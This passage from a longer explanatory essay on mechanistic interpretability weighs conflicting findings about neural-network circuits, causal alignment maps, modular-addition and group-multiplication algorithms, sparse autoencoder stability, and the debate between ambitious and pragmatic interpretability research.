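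Some labellings assign different gates to the same unit. In one circuit, two first-layer units, C and D, feed into a unit E. C is on unless both inputs are 1, and D is on only when both are 0. Under one labelling, E is on when C or D is on, and under another, E copies C.

| Inputs equal to 1 | C | D | "C or D" | "Copy of C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
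| Possible only by intervention | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The labels conflict, like OR and AND for the fire alarm. No input produces the last row, so someone has to set C and D by hand to decide between them.

A different unit in the same circuit has three activation levels, for neither input on, one on and both on. Depending on where we draw the line between "off" and "on", the unit separates either "exactly one" or "both" from the other cases. Méloux and colleagues count these as different interpretations, but both are true of the unit, and a researcher who reported all three levels would not need either interpretation.

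So the figure of 45,543 reflects how permissive the criteria are more than how many ways the network might work. The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss because they contain different parts, however anyone labels them. Selecting for the smallest size still left more than one circuit, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### When the mapping can be anything

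The search just described required each intermediate result to sit in particular units. Most researchers relax this requirement by using an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They look for the algorithm's variables in that list. After a swap, they apply the map in reverse to get activations the network can use. The map is usually linear, which amounts to choosing new axes for the space of activations.

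The definition of causal alignment doesn't require a linear map, though. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The theorem makes some further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Each layer's activations still identify the input exactly.
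- In each layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. Roughly, it holds because a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would return after the swap, and produce activations that make the network return the same output. The map itself is then computing the algorithm, so the perfect score isn't evidence about the network.

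Sutter and colleagues showed that maps of this kind can be found in practice. They trained non-linear maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, using a task called indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence mentions two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone, and the model has to name Juana. With these maps, models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%, even though they can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's score followed the model's progress much more closely.

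Testing the map on new cases detects some of this. When the test sentences used names not in the map's training data, the IIA was low, so the map had probably memorised facts about particular names. But in a simpler task about whether pairs of items match, a complex map scored over 80% on unseen inputs, even though that network also had random weights.

Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, they can confirm any algorithm they like. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit that they can't justify this formally. How well an IIA supports an algorithm therefore depends on the kind of map the researcher allowed. A sensible precaution would be to report the score that the same kind of map gets on an untrained network. If two researchers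 use unrestricted maps and each report perfect alignment for a different algorithm, we have no reason yet to believe either.

### Two studies of many circuits

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers use programs that search for a small set of important connections. Each run returns one circuit. Two studies from 2026 ran such programs many times and seem to have reached opposite conclusions.

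Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the search program the same and varied the inputs. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They drew the tokens (words or pieces of words) from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran the search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

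The circuits looked specialised because different bands gave different connections and rare tokens gave larger circuits. But connections found in only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the copying. They call this pattern phantom specialization. As a check, they trained small networks on a task that required two mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

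Mahale (2026), in the single-author preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, instead varied the analysis. He chose seven settings that competent analysts might disagree about, such as how to switch off a connection and how to measure the effect. Of the 15,840 combinations he tried, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the sort a company might file under the EU's AI Act, and 73.2% of pairs of circuits led to different statements. Mahale also compared what the circuits do and concluded that they are not interchangeable. He presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

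| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model |
| Tasks | Copying sequences, with a smaller study of subject–verb agreement | Indirect object identification |
| What varied | Token frequency and repeated runs | Seven analysis settings |
| Main comparison of function | Performance on other bands, and swaps of activations | Whether two circuits get the same examples right |

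Both results can be true because they concern different models, tasks and sources of variation. They would conflict only if we turned them into general claims about circuits for the same task, and neither study supports such a claim. Mahale says he tested one model on one task.

His measure of function also shows less than he concludes from it. Two circuits gave matching verdicts on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. The formula is

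$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect by chance. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of examples, which is about the accuracy of Mahale's best group. By chance alone, they would agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of examples. A kappa near 0 then means only that their few errors fall on unrelated examples, which is compatible with a shared mechanism that each circuit captures slightly imperfectly. At the other extreme, his least accurate group was right on only 51% of examples. If the test is a choice between the two names, that is hardly better than guessing. Circuits that fail at a task in different ways don't show that the network performs it in different ways.

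The most common filed statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to many parts, mostly in early layers. The next, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few parts, mostly in late layers. Both could be true of the same network, because a circuit with ten connections, mostly late, could be part of a circuit with 10,000 connections, mostly early. Mahale says that the two statements contradict each other, but his more careful comparison of circuits of equal size is stronger evidence of a problem. The layers that dominated still differed in 27.1% of those pairs.

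To find out whether the studies' results conflict, someone would need to apply both sets of tests to circuits of the same size and accuracy in the same model. Mahale plans to repeat his study on a Pythia model but with the same task, which would remove only one of the differences between the studies. Both studies give reason not to call the output of one run "the circuit" for a behaviour.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers run it on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected part, rather than only those the program chose, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by 85 percentage points. Two people could therefore report very different errors for the same circuit and both be right about what they measured.

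### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can compare explanations more precisely when they know what algorithms a network might use. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12, and found two algorithms that both start by placing the numbers around a circle.

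The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles, much as we do when we read a clock. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a 12-hour clock, 12 and 1, 10 and 3, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. Their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre, which passes between 12 and 1 on one side and between 6 and 7 on the other. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint.

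This method has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10. The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer $c$ reflect this:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

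Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs and $w$ is the angle for a step of 1. Both scores are normally highest for the right answer, but the pizza score shrinks as the inputs get closer to being opposite each other.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to test two networks. Model B was a standard small transformer with attention, which controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. Attention makes it easy to multiply two inputs, as the clock algorithm requires. In Model A, attention was constant. The score for the right answer depended strongly on $a - b$ in Model A but not in Model B. When the researchers kept only one of Model A's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The clock algorithm also predicts that the output will usually respond differently to a small change in one input than to a small change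 in the other. On a measure where 100% means identical responses, Model A scored 99% and Model B 33%.

The claims "Model A uses the pizza algorithm" and "Model B uses the clock algorithm" are compatible because they describe different networks. But Zhong and colleagues' results conflict with the more general claim that networks of this kind learn the clock algorithm. A disagreement about which algorithm Model A uses would also be a conflict, and measuring how the model's scores depend on $a - b$ would largely settle it.

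Even within Model A, though, speaking of "the" algorithm is a simplification, because the network has several circles, with the numbers in a different order around each. Inputs that are opposite on one circle therefore aren't opposite on another. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Two researchers who each found a different circle would have found different parts of one procedure.

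### Rival accounts of group multiplication

Group multiplication led to a more direct dispute. Take the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and has to predict the result of carrying out one after the other. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe two earlier explanations of how small networks do this:

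- Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, a grid of numbers. It multiplies the two matrices and picks the answer whose matrix fits the product.
- Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that the network relies on cosets, which are sets such as "all reorderings that move object 2 to position 4". When the right answer isn't in a given set, some units raise the scores of the answers outside it.

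Both groups studied the same task and the same kind of network, so we can't reconcile their explanations by appealing to different networks or aims.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 new networks on this task and found that every one had both the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed and the one that Stander and colleagues had noticed. Both groups had correctly described the individual units, but neither had explained precisely how the units work together. Wu and colleagues proposed an explanation based on sets of points that the reorderings shuffle among themselves. The simplest case has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and at least one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. If the units combine as Wu and colleagues propose, the network's calculation treats all $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ inputs alike, so checking one input is enough to check them all.

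They tested explanations by turning them into compact proofs, which are short calculations that guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Work out by how much the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Work out the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
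4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3. The real network must get these right.

A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because a network that doesn't fit the explanation will differ from it too much in step 3. Running the network on all 14,400 inputs gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful when it gives a good guarantee in less time.

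A test based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected those and found that many did not fit the explanation, for example because some pairs of points had no unit. A test based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues built no such test for the matrix explanation, which had left the multiplication step as a black box.

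This is strong evidence for the new account in nearly half of the networks, but it doesn't refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a useless guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since whoever turns the informal description into a calculation may do it too pessimistically. They also took a network for which the coset explanation couldn't be true and repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support that explanation. The results were in the same direction as before, so those interventions can't be used to tell a correct coset explanation from an incorrect one.

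Much of the dispute therefore came from treating a true description of the units as a complete account of the algorithm. The new account also explains why networks in the earlier work learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix far more often than another of the same size. On this account, the common kind needs at least 25 units and the rare kind at least 100.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, have since tried to describe the clock, the pizza and cosets as one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. They argue that the units in both clock and pizza networks respond to approximate cosets, which are sets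 of answers that are close together once we suitably reorder the numbers around the circle. Each set contains many possible answers, but combining several sets singles out the right one.

McCracken and colleagues present the clock and the pizza as two ways to carry out this one abstract algorithm. But Model A still performs poorly on opposite inputs and Model B doesn't, so anyone who wants to predict errors needs the more detailed description. Whether the two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail "algorithm" includes, so that part of the disagreement is verbal. The link to reordering objects is less certain. McCracken and colleagues point out that their approximate cosets generalise the cosets in Stander and colleagues' explanation, but they offer universality across groups as a hypothesis for others to test.

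### Same description, spare part or undecided rival

Suppose two researchers at the bank each find a circuit for refusals. Both circuits have an error close to 0, but they share few connections. This could happen for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

The researchers may have described one mechanism twice, as happened with the XOR formulas that differed only in wording. If they can translate one account into the other, and no intervention could distinguish the two, they should keep whichever is easier to use.

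Or the network may have a backup. The researchers can test this by switching off the connections that belong only to the first circuit, then those that belong only to the second, and then both sets. If refusals stay the same after either loss but change after both, each set can stand in for the other, like the two smoke detectors. If refusals stay the same even after both losses, the network didn't need the connections that distinguish the circuits. The shared connections may be enough, as they were in Bayat Makou and colleagues' models, or there may be a third circuit that neither researcher found. If each loss on its own changes the refusals, the network needs both sets, and neither researcher has the full explanation.

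Makelov and colleagues' warning about unused pathways also applies to these tests, so the tests show what the network can do without a part, but not necessarily what that part does in an ordinary run. A structure may also remain after it has stopped being useful. Zhong and colleagues found extra circles that were clearly visible in how Model A represented numbers, but those circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy and played little part in the model's answers. The researchers suspect the circles had been useful earlier in training.

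If the two accounts predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried, they make conflicting claims that remain unsettled, and the bank should keep both on file until someone tries it. Meanwhile, either circuit is good enough for predicting refusals among ordinary applicants, but an engineer who removes postcodes from only one circuit may not stop the network from using postcodes.

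Mahale proposes that analysts try all the defensible settings, and that a company be allowed to file a claim with a regulator only if a large enough share of those settings, say 80%, lead to it. In his study, even the most common claim fell far short of that. The rule would stop a company from picking the one analysis that suits it, but agreement between settings doesn't make a claim true. If the analyses all used unrestricted alignment maps, they could all give a perfect score to an algorithm that the network doesn't run.

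## Are the disputes over sparse autoencoders about goals or facts?

Researchers have to choose the parts of a circuit before they can draw it. Some use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of individual units, but two SAEs trained on the same network can produce different features. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the method, what SAEs are good for, and whether it still makes sense to try to break a whole network into parts.

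### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations $h$ from one place in the network and computes a strength $\alpha_i$ for every entry in the dictionary. The decoder uses these strengths to combine the entries' directions $\phi_i$ into a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$\alpha = \sigma(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i + c.$$

In the simplest version, $\sigma$ replaces negative strengths with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$, the directions and the constants $b$ and $c$ over millions of activations to make the following loss small:

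$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\alpha).$$

The squared error measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activations. $S(\alpha)$ is a penalty that grows as more entries become active, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for a shorter list. A popular variant called TopK keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, so it needs no penalty. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary in advance.

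The loss has no term for concepts or for what the network later does with its activations. After training, a language model typically labels each entry by comparing passages that strongly activate it with passages that don't, then suggesting a description such as "Arabic text". Researchers then check how well the description predicts when the entry is active.

### Feature splitting and missing features

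In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic noticed that one feature in a small SAE often becomes several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. Their small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64 and text encoded in base64.

Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, uses only one. If both reconstruct the activations perfectly and each active entry adds 0.1 to the loss, the loss is 0.2 for the smaller dictionary and 0.1 for the larger one. Training therefore favours "blue square" as a single entry, even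 though colour and shape are the more basic properties.

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find canonical units. They define these as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

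To test completeness, they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. An entry that adds something new reduces the error, while one that duplicates existing entries increases it, because the reconstruction then counts the same information twice. They found both kinds. The new ones mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure".

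To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. They gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original entry from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

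The case against completeness seems stronger than the case against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one entry from another. The direction for Einstein could also be close to a sum of other directions even if the network never uses those directions separately.

### The same data with a different random seed

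Researchers can have a reason for choosing a dictionary size, but the choice of random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on the same data in the same order.

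They paired the entries so that the average similarity between partners was as high as possible. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoder and decoder matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of entries were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even when they compared nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of one SAE's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

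Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words, and the two had an alignment of only 0.10. Someone who trained only one of the SAEs would have seen one of these features and not known about the other.

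*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. That doesn't have to conflict with the later result. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier high figures came from smaller dictionaries and an older type of SAE, and they found that both increase the overlap. The results would conflict only if somebody claimed that SAEs in general are, or aren't, stable.

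Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which features disappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and a different seed. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Substrings appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features.

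More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often describe the same thing with different axes. Two surveyors can record the same positions in a town, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Their records agree on every location, although only one uses north as an axis. The researchers tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs found them in nearly every run. The other 20 lay in one plane, and the entries the SAEs learned for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

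In GPT-2, the unstable features covered largely the same space from run to run, which supports the suggestion. But that space was much bigger than a plane, taking up about 60% of the available dimensions by the researchers' measure, compared with 80% for the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove every unstable feature arises in this way.

### One true decomposition?

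Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers worry about feature splitting because they assume that a network has one correct decomposition. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had described the field's aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues reply that biologists rarely find one correct level of analysis. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism, and can itself be explained by ion channels opening and closing. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends largely on the researcher's aim. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their pluralism is close to Mitchell's integrative kind, in which findings have to fit together.

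The comparison with biology is inexact because ion channels are parts of a neuron, while base64 digits are a kind of base64 text. The argument still works for feature splitting, because "this is base64" and "this is a base64 digit" can both be true of the same character.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a view closer to the idea that networks have real natural divisions. They think a network that has learned to generalise contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations and representations it has learned. They call the ideal version the "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. They define an explanation as faithful if its intermediate results match the network's activations at every layer, so matching the network's outputs is not enough.

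Some of this is compatible with pluralism. Williams and colleagues can accept that the weights determine a single calculation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept both a coarse and a detailed description of it. The two sides still disagree about whether one way of dividing the network into parts is correct regardless of anyone's purposes.

Neither the SAE results nor Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own measure settles that disagreement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi aren't committed to the SAE's account of features, so they can attribute the results to flaws in the SAEs. Two SAEs that reconstruct the activations equally well would score about the same on the measure, even if they shared few features.

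Better evidence would come from the network's later layers. If every street in the surveyors' town runs north-east or north-west, the second surveyor's axes better describe how people get around, even though both sets of records are accurate. Similarly, if the later layers respond to changes along certain directions and ignore changes along others, there is more reason to call the first group joints. Standard SAE training doesn't measure these responses, because it rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction.

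### What a difference of aims can explain

Pluralism is a good response to some of these findings, but not to others:

| Finding | Can both descriptions be true? | Claim it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| A larger dictionary splits a feature | Yes, one is more detailed | One dictionary size gives the right features |
| A larger dictionary contains entirely new features | Yes, if neither is meant as a full list | The smaller dictionary lists everything the network represents |
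| A new seed gives different features | Yes, if they are different axes for the same space | Each entry is a unit that the network itself uses |
| A label fails on new inputs | No | The label |

The choice of SAE type can also depend on aims. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, at similar sparsity, an older type explained 83% of the variance in the activations and had 0.3% unstable features, while a TopK SAE explained 89% and had 9.8% unstable features. Someone might choose the older type to find the same features again later, or TopK to get more accurate reconstructions.

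The seed result is different because the model, data, settings and researcher's purpose were all the same, so different aims can't explain why the dictionaries differed. The dictionaries might still be compatible, like the surveyors' axes, but only as descriptions of the activations. That doesn't help an engineer who finds an entry labelled "postcode" in one SAE for the bank's network and concludes that the network has a postcode unit. If the next run lacks that entry, she needs an intervention on the network to support her claim. An auditor who finds no postcode entry and concludes that the network ignores postcodes makes a worse mistake, because his dictionary might also lack half the entries in another one.

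*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a label that was too broad. An SAE for Google's model Gemma 2 9B had an entry labelled "mentions of living rooms", which recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences but did much worse when the researchers translated the sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the entry was most active in English and not active at all in French. The label could be good enough for somebody who reads only English, but it is false as a general claim about the entry.

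### Whether SAEs are useful

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether SAEs improve probes. An ordinary probe is trained directly on a model's activations. For an SAE probe, they first passed the activations through an SAE, picked the 16 or 128 entries that differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained the probe on those. They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 datasets.

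Most of the comparison simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and uses it on new cases. It tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes didn't help when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test cases differed from the training cases.

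A weak comparison could have hidden this. When the researchers let SAE probes use every token in a passage but limited ordinary probes to the last one, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets. Once ordinary probes could also use the whole passage, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers found a stronger baseline, which discouraged them because they had wanted SAEs to win.

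Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. When they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples, SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes. They decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling up SAEs as one of its two main goals.

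These results count against the claim that SAEs make better detectors. They are compatible with the claim that SAE features are interpretable, because a feature can be easy to understand and still fail to improve a probe.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) think a difference of aims explains the mixed record of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Somebody who wants to detect happiness in tweets, or to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge, already knows the concept. SAEs do poorly at these tasks because their reconstructions give a probe less information than the original activations, and because people can usually get a model to mention something by asking. But somebody who wants to know what makes people click on headlines doesn't have a concept yet, and an SAE gives them a long but manageable list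 of candidates.

Peng and colleagues have two main examples of success:

- In a study of news headlines, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the text, selected the features that predicted how much attention a headline got, and turned their labels into hypotheses. More of these were statistically significant than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful.
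- Researchers at Anthropic, using a close relative of SAEs, studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, a feature for "rabbit" was already active, which suggested that the model planned its rhyme. Further interventions supported this.

The difference in aims doesn't fully account for the results. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to discover unknown concepts, ones they hadn't been looking for. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an SAE entry that responded to bad grammar repeatedly conflicted with the dataset's labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. In another dataset, a punctuation entry was good at distinguishing AI-written text from human-written text, because the AI text more often ended in a full stop. But the researchers reached the same conclusions when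 they went back to an ordinary probe. Peng and colleagues, in turn, acknowledge increasingly positive results for SAEs on known concepts, such as steering a model after careful selection of features.

However, the comparison in the discovery cases may have been unfair to SAEs. By the time the researchers turned to the ordinary probe, they already knew what was wrong with the datasets, and it's much easier to confirm a problem than to notice it. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that an ordinary probe finds only one broad feature, while an SAE can separate several. And on the grammar sentences with wrong labels, a classifier based on the single SAE entry did considerably better than the ordinary probe. A fairer test would give two groups the same flawed datasets, let only one group use SAEs, and count how many flaws each finds.

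The same five researchers wrote the position paper and carried out the main study, so most of the evidence for discovery is also less independent than it looks. This is a reason to want replications by others, though not to reject the study, which did compare SAEs with other methods.

The two success stories also support different kinds of claims. The headline study produced claims about readers. As Peng and colleagues note, once researchers have a hypothesis, they can label the headlines directly and no longer need the SAE. It then doesn't matter whether another seed would have given different features. The couplet study produced a claim about the model, so it needed interventions. A bank that uses an SAE to get ideas for its next audit is in the same position as the headline researchers. But if it tells a regulator that the SAE shows which factors its network uses, it needs evidence from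 interventions.

Some of the dispute over whether SAEs are useful is verbal, because people mean useful for different tasks. Whether SAEs are better than the alternatives at discovery is a factual question, and the evidence is still limited.

### Whether to keep trying to reverse-engineer networks

Some researchers hope to go beyond listing a network's features and explain the whole network in terms a person can follow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for ambitious work in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A month later, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott replied with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes its move away from full reverse-engineering. Nanda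 had also co-written the studies by Leask and by Kantamneni. Critics of the move have since defended the longer-term programme.

| | Aim | Forecast | Where effort should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Finding dangerous problems inside models before they become very powerful | Something like a brain scan for AI is likely within 5 to 10 years, but AI may advance too fast for that to help | Much more interpretability research, including at other companies |
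| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Making AI systems safe and reliable | Nobody is likely to understand such complex systems by working up from small parts | Studying and controlling large-scale patterns inside models |
| Nanda and colleagues | Solving problems that matter for making advanced AI go well | Deep and reliable understanding won't arrive in time | Concrete problems, with regular tests of whether a method helps |
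| Defenders of the long-term programme | Understanding networks | Understanding will pay off in ways nobody can specify yet | Continued basic research |

The aims are closer than the titles suggest. Most of these people want safer AI and see understanding as a means to it. The camps also overlap, since *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists both Nanda and Amodei under pragmatic interpretability, which it estimates occupies the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

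The forecasts conflict more, but they aren't always about the same thing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In his introduction to a 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead", because the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman AI. Both could be right, since a tool could detect most problems without giving anyone a deep understanding of the model. Nanda's forecast also depends on how fast AI advances, so someone could agree with it and still think researchers could reverse-engineer a network given 30 years.

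Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt goes further, because more time wouldn't necessarily remove it. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which people can't usefully explain by tracking every small part. Williams and colleagues reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that the field is reductionist, arguing that a mechanistic explanation can be high-level. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the pair's doubt, since researchers could study a large model at any level and still fail to understand it.

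The SAE results are only limited evidence about these forecasts. They are evidence against one route to full understanding, which is to train ever larger SAEs until one lists every feature, but they don't rule out other methods.

People can also agree on the aim and the forecast and still disagree about where effort should go. Nanda and colleagues address their advice to researchers who share their goals, and say only that more of them should take the pragmatic approach "on the margin", which leaves room for some to continue with ambitious work. Google DeepMind's post also allows curiosity-driven research, as long as researchers limit their time on it and check their findings on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a problem they care about. The post recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning.

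A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton couldn't have foreseen how understanding mechanics would change the world, particularly if he had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. This is a good argument for funding some research without a clear use, but it is less helpful for deciding which research to fund, because most such research doesn't prove as important as Newton's.

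*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, criticises judging interpretability tools by a chosen measure of performance. The probing results show why this could be a problem. Kantamneni and colleagues admit that even a list of the model's true features might improve probes only slightly. If so, a method could reveal exactly how a network works and still perform worse than a simple probe, and a team that used probing as its proxy task would abandon it. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest testing SAEs on small models whose true features researchers already know, such as ones trained on board games. That would separate the question of whether SAEs find the right features from whether those features are useful.

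Defenders of ambitious work also need a test of this kind. If neither a proxy task nor a known answer can count against their programme, nobody can tell whether it is making progress. Amodei's 2027 goal is easier to test because it has a date. But checking whether a tool detects most of a model's problems requires knowing what the problems are, so researchers would probably have to plant some in advance and see how many the tool finds.

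## Do behavioural tests and internal evidence answer the same question?

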